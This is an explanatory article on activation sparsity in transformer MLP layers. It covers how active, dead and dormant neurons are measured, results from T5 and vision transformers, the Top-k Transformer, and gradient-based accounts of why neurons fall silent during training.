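# Activation sparsity and dormant neurons in transformer MLP layers

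## How an MLP layer works and how its sparsity is measured

Activation sparsity is the tendency of a neural network's hidden units, or neurons, to output zero or close to zero on most inputs. Researchers have studied it closely in transformers, the networks behind most large language models, and especially in their MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. A trained MLP layer may use only a few percent of its neurons on any one piece of text, and some neurons stay inactive on all the text researchers run through the model. Sparsity matters to engineers because a computer can skip multiplications by zero. It also matters to people who try to explain what a model computes, because a short list of active neurons looks easier to study.

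### From tokens to neurons

Software first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the feed-forward network or FFN. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

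The MLP layer handles each token's vector on its own. Write x for the vector that enters the layer. Leaving out constant terms, the output is

f(x) = Σᵢ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where the sum runs over the layer's neurons. Neuron i has two weight vectors. The dot product of the first, kᵢ, with x gives a single number, the pre-activation, which is large when x points strongly in the direction of kᵢ. The activation function σ, a fixed nonlinear function, turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation. The layer then multiplies the second vector, vᵢ, by that activation and adds the result to the residual stream. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call kᵢ a key and vᵢ a value, by analogy with a memory that returns stored items when a query matches them.

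Many models also add biases, which are a constant for each pre-activation and a constant vector for the output. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the sum with both biases and puts the usual number of neurons at four times the length of x. For example, T5-Base, a text model that *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) studied in detail, has vectors of length 768 and 3,072 neurons per layer. The two-thirds share of parameters follows from this ratio. If x has length d, then 4d neurons with two vectors each hold 8d² numbers, compared with 4d² in the attention layer.

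If σ(kᵢ · x) = 0, the neuron's term is 0 · vᵢ, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream for that token. The same neuron may contribute a great deal for the next token, which has a different x. When the activation is zero, the computer can skip the multiplication by vᵢ, but it first has to compute kᵢ · x to find out that the activation is zero, unless it can predict this.

### Activation functions and exact zeros

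Whether a neuron can output exactly zero depends on the activation function σ. The original transformer used ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Primer* (So et al., 2021) reports an automated search over transformer designs in which the most effective single change was to square ReLU's output. GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, multiplies the pre-activation z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies z by the logistic function of z instead.

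| Function | Formula | Output at z = −3 | at z = −1 | at z = 2 | Exact zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 | 0 | 2 | for every z ≤ 0 |
| Squared ReLU | max(0, z)² | 0 | 0 | 4 | for every z ≤ 0 |
| GELU | z Φ(z) | −0.004 | −0.159 | 1.954 | only at z = 0 |
| SiLU | z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) | −0.142 | −0.269 | 1.762 | only at z = 0 |

GELU and SiLU produce practically no exact zeros, because a pre-activation almost never lands exactly on z = 0. In *ReLU Strikes Back*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023) found that 96–97% of activations were zero in three OPT models, which use ReLU, compared with 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and none in Llama 7B, which uses SiLU. These counts exaggerate the difference between the functions. The formula z / (1 + e^(−βz)) gives SiLU at β = 1, comes close to GELU at β = 1.7 and approaches ReLU as β grows, so the functions differ only in how sharply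 they cut off negative inputs. For GELU and SiLU models, researchers therefore look for activations small enough to ignore. *Sparsing Law* (2024), for instance, defines sparsity by the neurons that contribute only weakly to the layer's output, so the measured sparsity depends on the threshold for a weak contribution.

Most recent language models also use a gated MLP, a design that Shazeer (2020) tested in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*. Here each neuron takes two dot products with x and multiplies them:

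f(x) = Σᵢ σ(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

The first factor, σ(gᵢ · x), is the gate, and the second, uᵢ · x, is the up-projection. Multiplying by vᵢ is the down-projection. With ReLU as σ (ReGLU), the product is exactly zero whenever gᵢ · x is zero or negative. With GELU (GEGLU) or SiLU (SwiGLU), it is exactly zero only if one of the two factors happens to be exactly zero. Squared ReLU is a special case of ReGLU in which gᵢ and uᵢ are the same vector. If z is the dot product of that vector with x, the product is max(0, z) · z, which equals max(0, z)².

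A gated neuron has three weight vectors and an ordinary one has two, so a raw count of active neurons isn't directly comparable between the two designs. To compare models of equal size, Shazeer cut the number of neurons in the gated models by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. After full training, the log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) was 1.677 for plain ReLU, 1.645 for ReGLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. These were single runs, but they suggest that most of the gain came from the gate and little from giving up ReLU's zeros. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that current models mostly combine gating with SiLU or GELU and have no strict zeros.

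Because σ acts on each neuron's value separately, rotating the hidden layer would change which values ReLU sets to zero, whereas the residual stream could be rotated, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing what the model computes. The neurons therefore give the hidden layer a set of special directions, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. This is why interpretability researchers examine neurons one at a time, though a neuron may not correspond to a meaningful feature of the text.

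### Counting active neurons

Sparsity can be measured for one token, for one neuron over many tokens, or for a whole body of text. Under ReLU, a neuron is active when its output is above zero. The activation ratio is the share of a layer's neurons that are active on a given token, and activation sparsity is one minus that ratio. A neuron's firing frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. Another measure, used in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024), is the number of neurons that are active on at least one token in a sequence or batch of sequences.

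An invented ReLU layer with five neurons, run on four tokens, shows how far these measurements can diverge. The cells hold activations.

| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Firing frequency | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 100% | 2.00 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 1.00 |
| C | 0 | 7.8 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 1.95 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |
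| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Activation ratio | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | (average 40%) | (average 1.00) |

Each token activates two of the five neurons, so the activation ratio is 40% and the sparsity is 60% for every token. The firing frequencies of individual neurons range from 0% to 100%. Four of the five neurons (80%) fire at least once over the whole sequence.

The average firing frequency always equals the average activation ratio, because both are the number of nonzero cells (here 8) divided by the total number of cells (20). Average sparsity therefore does not measure how activity is spread over neurons. If A and B fired on every token and the other three neurons never did, the activation ratio would still be 40% on each token, but the share of neurons in use over the sequence would fall from 80% to 40%. Deleting the three inactive neurons would not change any output on this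 text.

In a trained model, a layer can use few of its neurons on each token but most of them over a batch. In a six-layer ReLU transformer that Wild and Anderson trained, the fifth layer used 2.6% of its neurons on an average token and 86.1% over a batch of 8,192 tokens. The difference was smaller in the first layer, which used 4.1% per token and 13.3% over the batch.

Mirzadeh and colleagues use the term aggregated sparsity for the share of neurons still unused after the first t tokens. In the table, it falls from 60% to 40% to 20%, then stays at 20%. If each neuron fired at random, independently on each token, a layer with sparsity s would have a share sᵗ still unused after t tokens. At 97% sparsity and 150 tokens, that is about 1%. Mirzadeh and colleagues found about 50% in OPT-6.7B and concluded that nearby tokens reuse the same neurons. Reuse probably explains part of the gap, but neurons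 that hardly ever fire on any text would also raise aggregated sparsity, as neuron E does in the table.

### Dead and dormant neurons

Neuron E is dead on these four tokens, but so few tokens are very weak evidence about the neuron. A dead neuron is one that is never active on a stated body of test data, so the label depends heavily on how much data is used. A neuron that fires at random on one token in 100,000 has a 92% chance of never firing in a batch of 8,192 tokens. It would fire about 200 times in the data that Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) used to look for dead neurons in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, which had more than 20 million tokens from varied sources. The researchers acknowledge that some of the neurons they count as dead may still respond to patterns too rare to appear in that data.

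The word also suggests that the neuron cannot recover, but some inactive neurons do. ReLU is flat below zero, so a neuron that is inactive on every training example receives no gradient, the signal that training uses to adjust weights. Its input x can still change, though, because the layers beneath it keep training. Wild and Anderson saw neurons that were unused in the first batch of training become active later. To test how long this remains possible, they took one batch at step 50,000 of a million-step run, marked the neurons that were inactive throughout it (about 30% of the total), and held them at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy did not differ measurably from that of an ordinary run, while holding a random 30% at zero made performance collapse. That model, at least, could do without the neurons that were inactive at that stage.

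The term dormant neuron comes from reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error. In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) score each neuron by dividing the mean absolute value of its activation by the average of that quantity over the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. The scores in a layer average 1 (the statement in the paper that they sum to 1 is a slip). The layer average in the table is also 1, so the last column gives the scores directly. At τ = 0.1, the value Sokar and colleagues mostly used when reviving dormant neurons, D and E are both dormant. At τ = 0.025 only E is dormant, and at τ = 0 a dormant ReLU neuron is a dead one.

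Neuron D fires twice as often as B, but D is dormant and B is not, because the score measures mean activation size rather than how often a neuron fires. A neuron with a low score can still be useful. Its effect on the residual stream depends on the length of vᵢ as well as on the activation, and a neuron that fires strongly on one token in a thousand has a tiny mean even if it matters a lot for that token. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) argues that in newer network designs for reinforcement learning, the size of a neuron's activation is often a poor guide to how much the neuron can still learn.

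### Pruning and mixture-of-experts models

Two other techniques are also called sparsity. One is weight pruning, which removes parameters from a trained model for every input. In the invented layer, one could prune E without changing the output on this text, but pruning B would damage the output on token 1 and pruning C the output on token 2. Activation sparsity leaves all the parameters in place, so the model takes up as much storage as before, and the saving comes from not using most of them on a given token. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that pruning individual weights scatters zeros across a matrix, while an inactive neuron lets the hardware skip a whole row, which makes it much easier to speed up the model.

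A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP layer in a block with several, called experts, and a small trained component called the router selects one or a few of them for each token. Which parts are active depends on the input, as with activation sparsity. But the designers set the number of experts, and usually the number used per token, before training, and the router turns each expert on or off as a whole. An ordinary MLP layer has no router, and each neuron's own pre-activation determines whether it contributes. A model can have both kinds of sparsity, since each expert is itself an MLP layer and many of its neurons may be inactive on the tokens it receives.

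## T5 and vision transformers: few neurons fire on each token

An ordinary MLP layer has no router, but in *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) added one to layers that were already trained. This worked because few neurons were active at a time. They mainly used T5, a family of Google text models with ReLU in the MLP layers, which they fine-tuned (trained further on particular tasks) at four sizes from 60 million to 3 billion parameters. In T5-Large, which has 700 million parameters, 90% of inputs activated less than 5% of the neurons. Zhang and colleagues contrasted this with the 10–50% that Geva and colleagues had found in models trained on less data.

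To build the experts, they measured how strongly each pair of neurons fired together and grouped those that did into sets of 32. This divided the 4,096 neurons in a T5-Large layer into 128 experts. A small added network predicted from the layer's input which experts would be most active, and the model computed only those. With 20% of the neurons in use, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 95.4% on judging sentiment, from 89.5% to 87.5% on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and from 81.3% to 79.0% on reading comprehension. When they formed and chose the experts at random, the scores were 65.9%, 36.3% and 29.2%, and the last two are close to guessing. A fifth of the layer's neurons is therefore enough for these tasks if they are selected to suit each input.

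Zhang and colleagues started from already-trained models and did not determine what caused the sparsity. Li and colleagues at Google followed the neurons through training and measured many more models. They showed that the effect was general and named it the "lazy neuron phenomenon".

### From half the neurons to 83 of 3,072

Li and colleagues studied one text model and one image model. They trained T5 on C4, a large collection of web text, using span corruption, in which the model learns to fill in short runs of tokens that have been removed. T5 has an encoder, which reads the damaged text, and a decoder, which writes the missing tokens. The Base version has 12 layers in each.

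For images, they used the vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. ViT-B/16, the version they used most, has 12 layers with the same dimensions as those of T5-Base. They trained it to classify the 14 million pictures of ImageNet-21k into about 21,000 categories. ViT normally uses GELU, which they replaced with ReLU so that they could count active neurons without choosing a threshold. Accuracy on ImageNet-21k barely changed, from 47.78% with GELU to 47.58% with ReLU.

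| Model and stage | Activation ratio | Active neurons out of 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base before training | about 50% | about 1,536 |
| T5-Base after training, average over layers | 2.7% | 83 |
| T5-Base after training, sparsest layer | 1.1% | 34 |
| T5-Base after training, densest layer | 12.0% | 369 |
| ViT-B/16 after training, average over layers | 6.3% | 194 |

The starting value of 50% follows from the random initial weights, which make a pre-activation as likely to be positive as negative. Most of the fall comes early in training, after which the ratio stays fairly stable. (In their abstract Li and colleagues put the final T5-Base average at 3.0% instead of 2.7%.)

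The share of neurons that fire is low, and nearly the same, on training and evaluation data. A ViT trained on ImageNet-1k was about as sparse as one trained on the full ImageNet dataset, which has about ten times as many images. A T5 model also stayed sparse after fine-tuning on question answering. Every layer was sparse, though the first few and last few tended to be denser than those in the middle. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used naturally sparse transformers trained on ImageNet-1k and C4 as baselines.

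Other kinds of network were less sparse. In two ResNets, which are convolutional image models, more than 10% of activations were nonzero in every layer. In the MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention, more than 50% were nonzero in the MLP layers that mix information between patches. Li and colleagues suggested that those layers, with 384 neurons, might be too narrow.

Li and colleagues had changed ViT's activation function to ReLU, so they plotted the pre-activations in BERT, an older Google text model, to check whether ReLU itself created the sparsity. The pre-activations centred on zero at the start of training, but most soon became negative, with GELU as well as with ReLU. With tanh, whose outputs are symmetric around zero, no sparsity appeared and accuracy was markedly worse. To look for the cause of the sparsity, they also trained ViTs on random labels and random images and analysed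 the first gradient step mathematically.

### How the firing is spread over neurons

The 2.7% average does not show whether the same 83 neurons fire on every token. To find out, Li and colleagues ran 800 examples from C4, each 512 tokens long (409,600 tokens in total), through a publicly released T5-Base model and measured how often each neuron in the first encoder layer fired.

A few neurons fired on around half of the tokens, but about 93.5% fired on fewer than 10%, and 99% fired on more than 1%. In a layer of 3,072 neurons, that means roughly 200 fired on at least 10% of tokens, 2,840 on between 1% and 10%, and 30 on 1% or less. No neuron was dead, and the least active one fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or about four times in the whole sample.

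So most of this layer's neurons are inactive on any one token, but nearly all of them fire on some tokens over a body of text. Li and colleagues conclude that sparse activation does not mean one can remove the neurons. They describe the other layers as qualitatively similar, though the exact percentages can't hold in the sparsest ones. In a layer with an activation ratio of 1.1%, the average neuron fires on 1.1% of tokens, so 99% of the neurons could exceed 1% only if almost all of them fired about equally often. The absence of dead neurons in this T5 model also doesn't generalize to all transformers, since the OPT models have many.

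Zhang and colleagues found a similar inequality among groups of neurons. They split each encoder layer of T5-Small into 64 experts of 32 neurons each and let the model use 20% of them on each input from the sentiment task. Some experts were used on more than 80% of inputs and others on fewer than 10%. In the last layer, the inputs to a rarely used expert were more similar to one another than to the inputs of other experts, which was not true of the most used experts. This suggests that the often used experts do general work and the rarely used ones handle special cases, although the evidence is about groups and not single neurons.

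### Larger models: a smaller share, a larger number

Larger T5 models are sparser. In the 3-billion-parameter version that Zhang and colleagues tested, 80% of inputs activated less than 3% of the neurons. In the 60-million-parameter version, only about 60% of inputs activated 3% or less. The larger model also kept nearly 98% of its performance on two of the three tasks with just 10% of its neurons, while the smallest model needed 30–40%.

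Some evidence suggests that sparsity goes with model size rather than with accuracy, which also rises with size. Zhang and colleagues trained a T5-Small to imitate the outputs of T5-Large, a technique known as distillation. The smaller model's reading-comprehension score rose from 44.7% to 50.6%, but its activity stayed close to that of an ordinary T5-Small. This evidence is modest because the distilled model still scored far below T5-Large's 81.3%.

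The standard T5 sizes differ in several ways at once. For instance, T5-Small has 6 encoder layers and 2,048 neurons per layer, while T5-Large has 24 and 4,096. Li and colleagues therefore took a standard T5 and changed either the number of layers or the number of neurons per layer, keeping everything else fixed. When they varied depth, the activation ratio fell below 1% in many of the middle layers of the 32-layer model but stayed above that in every layer of the shallower models. They cautiously call deeper models "arguably sparser", which fits a difference concentrated in the middle layers.

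In experiments that varied layer width, wider layers had more active neurons but a lower activation ratio, because the number of active neurons grew proportionally less than the width. As an invented example, if doubling a layer from 3,072 to 6,144 neurons raised the active count from 83 to 120, the ratio would drop from 2.7% to 2.0% even though 37 more neurons fired on each token. The same pattern held for ResNet-18, where doubling and quadrupling the width lowered the ratio in every layer but the last.

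The percentage of neurons that are active determines what share of its computation a model can skip, and that share grows with width. The number of active neurons determines how much computation remains, and how much work it takes a researcher to inspect every neuron that contributed to a token's output. T5-11B, the largest standard version, has 65,536 neurons per layer, so 655 would still be active at a ratio of 1%.

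These runs do not separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training. Li and colleagues trained their T5 models for 100,000 steps by default, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data. Szatkowski and colleagues later found that activation sparsity also varies with model size in current models, as well as with architecture and task.

### The Top-k Transformer

In T5-Base, each of the two matrix multiplications in an MLP layer takes 2 × 768 × 3,072, or about 4.7 million, arithmetic operations per token. With 83 active neurons, the second multiplication needs only 2 × 768 × 83, or about 127,000. The first must still compute all 3,072 pre-activations, so the total falls by a little less than half. Li and colleagues proposed a fast approximate search for the neurons whose weight vectors best match the input, which would also reduce the first multiplication,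 but they did not test it.

Natural sparsity has two other drawbacks for anyone who wants to save computation. Some tokens activate many more neurons than the average, and at the start of training half of all neurons are active. To control both, Li and colleagues built the Top-k Transformer, which keeps the k largest activations in each MLP layer and sets the rest to zero:

f(x) = Σ σ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ, summed only over the k neurons with the largest activations on x

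(The number k is unrelated to the weight vectors kᵢ.) The limit applies during and after training, and setting k to the full width of the layer gives the ordinary model.

The limit reduced accuracy only slightly. T5 with k = 64 and ViT with k = 256 closely matched their ordinary versions, with no retuning of the training settings. The drop was around 0.3% for ViT at k = 256 and the 3-billion-parameter T5 at k = 128. ViT also learned about as fast per training step as before. These limits are fairly mild, however. An ordinary ViT-B/16 already uses only 194 neurons on average, so a limit of 256 mostly affects tokens and layers with unusually many active neurons. For T5-Base, 64 is somewhat below the natural average of 83.

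Sparsity reduced arithmetic more than it reduced running time. With k at 128 or less, T5-11B used at most 0.2% of its neurons per layer, but it generated each token only about 10% faster on a single TPU, Google's AI chip. The first matrix multiplication in each MLP layer was still dense, and such chips can't skip scattered zeros efficiently.

Smaller models tolerate less. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026), in *Bug or Feature²*, imposed different levels of sparsity on a plain MLP, ResNet-18, a small vision transformer and GPT-nano, a very small language model. Pooling 79 combinations of model and sparsity, they found that performance stayed nearly flat up to about 70% sparsity and then fell sharply. They fitted the curve

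relative performance = 0.978 − 0.635 · s^16.72

where s is the sparsity. The second term, which gives the loss, is about 0.002 at s = 0.7, 0.11 at 0.9 and 0.32 at 0.96. ViT with k = 256 has a sparsity of at least 91.7% and lost far less than this curve would predict. The two results can both be right, since the curve averages over small and very different networks, and larger transformers are sparser to begin with. But it is a reason not to treat the T5 and ViT limits as safe for any model.

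The method also did not transfer directly to a newer design. In *Spark Transformer*, You, Wu and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the original study, tried it on Gemma-2 2B, a Google language model with a gated MLP and GELU. Keeping 8% of the neurons with a plain top-k step caused a large loss of quality in a shortened training run. The standard software routine for selecting the largest values also slowed training more than tenfold.

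Chong You and colleagues solved the speed problem by estimating a cutoff from the mean and standard deviation of the values, as if these followed a normal distribution, instead of sorting them. They also split the layer's input vector in two, using one part to choose the neurons and the other to compute the second factor of the gated product. The split improved quality as well as speed, which surprised them. With 1,106 of 13,824 neurons active and a similar limit on attention, the redesigned model came close to ordinary Gemma-2 on standard benchmarks. It generated text up to 1.79 times as fast on a CPU and 1.40 times as fast on a GPU.

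### Noise, calibration and what the limit adds

Li and colleagues also asked whether a tighter limit on how many neurons can fire makes a model more reliable. They trained a ViT on ImageNet-1k with k = 128, which lets at most 4.2% of the neurons in each layer fire, and compared it with an ordinary ViT, in which 5.67% fired on average.

| Test on ImageNet-1k | Ordinary ViT | Top-128 ViT |
|---|---|---|
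| Accuracy, clean training labels and pictures | 74.85% | 74.83% |
| Accuracy after training with 40% random labels | 59.44% | 62.13% |
| Accuracy after training with 80% random labels | 25.35% | 30.80% |
| Accuracy on pictures with Gaussian noise | 39.54% | 42.29% |
| Accuracy on pictures with impulse noise | 37.37% | 40.07% |
| Accuracy on pictures with shot noise | 38.56% | 40.68% |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 8.42% | 7.48% |

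In the label tests, the stated share of training pictures had random labels. With 80% random labels, the ordinary ViT began to memorise them after about 45,000 steps, and its training accuracy kept rising while its accuracy on new pictures fell. The Top-128 version kept improving on new pictures until the end. The picture-noise results are averages over five severity levels, for models trained on clean data. Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that gives its answers an average probability of 90% and is correct 82% of the time has an error of about 8%.

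The gains of two to five percentage points came with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Li and colleagues took them as a sign that sparsity helps to explain why large transformers generalise well. The experiment does not test that idea, because the ordinary ViT was already about 94% sparse. It compares a naturally sparse model with one made sparser by design, so it measures the effect of the added limit. Testing whether natural sparsity makes transformers robust would require a similar transformer that stayed dense. Li and colleagues also give a single figure per test, with no measure of variation between training runs.

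It is also unclear whether the number of active neurons produced the gains. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues replaced the top-k step with a penalty on the size of activations, added to the training objective. An L1 penalty grows with the absolute value of each activation, while an L2 penalty falls more heavily on large activations.

| Penalty and its weight | Activation ratio | Accuracy, clean pictures | Accuracy, Gaussian noise | Calibration error |
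|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.67% | 74.85% | 39.54% | 8.42% |
| L1, 0.001 | 5.39% | 75.03% | 42.42% | 7.75% |
| L1, 0.01 | 4.52% | 74.98% | 42.78% | 6.86% |
| L1, 0.1 | 3.34% | 74.55% | 41.90% | 6.28% |
| L1, 1.0 | 1.60% | 73.21% | 40.26% | 6.34% |
| L2, 0.1 | 4.43% | 74.67% | 40.48% | 7.64% |

The weakest L1 penalty hardly changed the activation ratio, yet it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise by 2.9 points, more than half of the largest gain in the table. The strongest L1 penalty cut the ratio to 1.60% but raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. Two models with nearly the same ratio, 4.52% under L1 and 4.43% under L2, differed by 2.3 points in accuracy under noise. Calibration follows the ratio more closely, but robustness to noise depends on something besides how many neurons fire. Li and colleagues suggest that suppressing the small activations, which L1 does more than L2, matters more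 than the size of the large ones.

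## Training on random data: why neurons fall silent

Ordinary training does not penalise activity, yet a transformer's activation ratio falls from about 50% to a few percent. Li and colleagues considered three possible reasons: the labels might organise the data so well that few neurons are needed, natural images and text might have a simple underlying structure, or a large model might have enough spare capacity to fit its training set with a handful of neurons. To test these, they trained ViT-B/16 on altered versions of ImageNet-21k, each designed to remove one of these possible causes.

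### Random labels, random images and endless noise

The label test replaced 50%, 70% or 100% of the labels with random ones. The image test replaced every picture with random pixels. The last test generated new pairs of random pictures and random labels throughout training, so no pair appeared twice.

| Training data | What the model could learn | Activation ratio after training |
|---|---|---|
| Real pictures and labels | Real patterns | 6.3% on average |
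| Real pictures, 50% or 70% random labels | Some real patterns, the rest by memorising | Lower than with real labels |
| Real pictures, 100% random labels | Only by memorising | Under 10% in every layer; first five layers sparser than with real labels, the other seven denser |
| Random pictures | Only by memorising | Under 10% in every layer; first four layers sparser than with real pictures, last few denser |
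| Endless random pictures and labels | Nothing | First four layers sparser than with real data; about 10–20% in layers five to eight |

In the last row, the labels had no connection to the pictures and the model could not memorise them, so the best it could do was give every class the same probability. Even so, the share of active neurons ended far below the initial 50%. Sparsity therefore requires neither useful structure in the data nor the ability to fit the training set. The data do affect how sparse each layer becomes, since the middle layers were clearly denser on endless noise than on real pictures.

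All these runs used the same architecture, loss function, weight initialization and optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Li and colleagues therefore tentatively suggested that the training process itself causes the sparsity. The choice of optimizer seems to matter less. They could not train T5 or ViT well with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), so they compared SGD with Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, on two ResNets. Adam produced sparser activations in some layers and similar sparsity in the rest.

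But other details of training can greatly affect how many neurons stay active. After 100,000 steps on C4, the T5-Base that Peng and colleagues trained in 2026 still had about 30% of its neurons active, compared with 2.7% in Li and colleagues' model after the same number of steps.

### The gradient on an active neuron

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the first step of training. Their theorem covers a network that ends in a ReLU layer followed by one more weight matrix. For a given input, neuron i has pre-activation pᵢ, activation aᵢ and output weights vᵢ. The network's output is f = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, the target is y, and the loss is the squared error ½‖f − y‖².

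A small increase in pᵢ changes the output only if the neuron is active, and then it moves f in the direction of vᵢ. The gradient on an active neuron is therefore

∂loss/∂pᵢ = (f − y) · vᵢ = aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + Σⱼ aⱼ(vⱼ · vᵢ) − y · vᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other neurons j. Before training, the output weights are random numbers with a mean of zero, and the weights of different neurons are uncorrelated. Over many random draws of the weights, vⱼ · vᵢ thus averages zero. So does y · vᵢ, because the draw does not depend on the target. Only the first term remains:

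average of ∂loss/∂pᵢ = aᵢ × average of ‖vᵢ‖²

This is positive for every active neuron. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so on average it lowers pᵢ.

In an invented example, two neurons with activations 2 and 1 feed a single output whose target is 1. Each output weight is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

| v₁ | v₂ | Output | Output minus target | Gradient on neuron 1 | Gradient on neuron 2 |
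|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

The average gradients, 2 and 1, equal the two activations, as the formula predicts. If gradient descent subtracts a tenth of the gradient, the pre-activations fall on average from 2 to 1.8 and from 1 to 0.9. In the third row, neuron 2 becomes more active because it happens to push the output towards the target. The theorem allows this because it describes only the average.

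In the example, the squared gap between output and target averages 6, and 5 of that comes from the two neurons' random contributions. The push exists because an active neuron mostly adds noise to the output at the start of training, and the quickest way to reduce the noise is to turn the neuron down. Li and colleagues prove the same result for cross-entropy, the loss used to train classifiers and language models, provided the output weights are all independent.

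The proof holds only at initialization, because after one training step the output weights depend on the targets and y · vᵢ no longer averages to zero. The proof also covers only the last layers of a network, whereas Li and colleagues found sparsity at every depth.

The theorem also doesn't show that neurons reach zero. The average gradient is proportional to the activation, so on a single input small steps would shrink the activation without ever making it zero. But a neuron uses the same weights for every input, so a step that lowers a strong response to one input also lowers the response to similar inputs, and can push the weakest of those responses to zero. Once the neuron's pre-activation is negative for an input, ReLU's gradient is zero, so training on that input can't reactivate the neuron.

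Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that the first training step isn't essential. They multiplied the output of each MLP layer in a ViT by a trainable number that started at zero, so no gradient reached the neurons on that step. The trained model was still sparser than an ordinary ViT in the layers near the output. A similar push could have begun once the multiplier moved away from zero, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

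### Negative weight drift

Shvetsov and colleagues extended the argument to deeper layers. For a fixed input, each ReLU in the later layers either passes its input on unchanged or replaces it with zero. Multiplying the later weight matrices together, with the rows that feed the zeroed ReLUs set to zero, therefore gives a single matrix that maps a layer's activations to the network's output. The gradient formula then applies to any layer, with the columns of this matrix as the vectors vᵢ.

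According to their theorem, these columns average zero at initialization, and the dot product of two different columns is zero or positive on average. Li and colleagues required the average dot product to be exactly zero. The weaker condition is enough because ReLU activations are never negative, so the extra terms can only add to the gradient. The argument still holds with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. The version for cross-entropy is approximate and assumes that the network's outputs are still close to zero.

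Shvetsov and colleagues then worked out how this gradient changes the weights. The gradient on a weight is the gradient on the pre-activation times the input that the weight multiplies. In a stack of ReLU layers, that input is an activation from the layer below, so it is never negative. The gradient on the pre-activation tends to be positive, so gradient descent tends to lower the weight. Lower weights on positive inputs produce lower pre-activations, and more neurons fall below zero. The researchers call this negative weight drift and describe it as a self-reinforcing loop. The loop also weakens as it continues, because the average gradient shrinks along with the activations that produce it.

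To check that the drift does not depend on real data, they trained a five-layer MLP on inputs and targets drawn at random from a normal distribution. Averaged over five runs, the weights drifted negative with ReLU, GELU and SiLU. The drift was weaker with GELU and SiLU, whose outputs can be slightly negative, and the last layer barely moved with either. The first layer did not drift with any of them. Its inputs are the random data, which are negative as often as positive, so the product of gradient and input has no consistent sign.

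The drift also depends on how many neurons are active. In another random-data experiment, Shvetsov and colleagues kept only the largest activations in a three-layer GELU network. The average weight stayed almost constant when they kept 10% of the activations, and the drift grew as they kept more. This is good evidence that positive activations drive the process.

In networks trained on real data, they counted how many pre-activations were negative. Under ReLU, this is the activation sparsity.

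| Model | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP without normalization | 70.8% | 63.6% | 61.0% |
| MLP with RMSNorm | 68.4% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| MLP with LayerNorm | 68.6% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-18 with batch normalization | 43.6% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| MaxViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer | 79.8% | 70.5% | 70.2% |
| GPT-nano | 89.0% | 89.3% | not tested |

Normalization layers rescale the numbers that pass through a network. Batch normalization and LayerNorm also subtract the mean, while RMSNorm, which most recent language models use, does not. Shvetsov and colleagues conclude that subtracting the mean suppresses the drift, and they note one exception in the table, ResNet-18.

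The table supports a narrower conclusion, since the MLP with LayerNorm has almost as many negative pre-activations as the one without normalization. The position of the normalization probably explains why ResNet-18 differs from the MLPs. ResNet-18 normalizes just before the activation function, which centres the pre-activations. In the MLPs, normalization comes before the weight matrix, which can still produce mostly negative numbers from centred inputs.

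Even the ResNet result is uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, a ResNet with GELU had 58.3% negative pre-activations instead of 43.0%. When Li and colleagues removed batch normalization from a ResNet-18, using a lower learning rate to keep training stable, its sparsity hardly changed in most layers.

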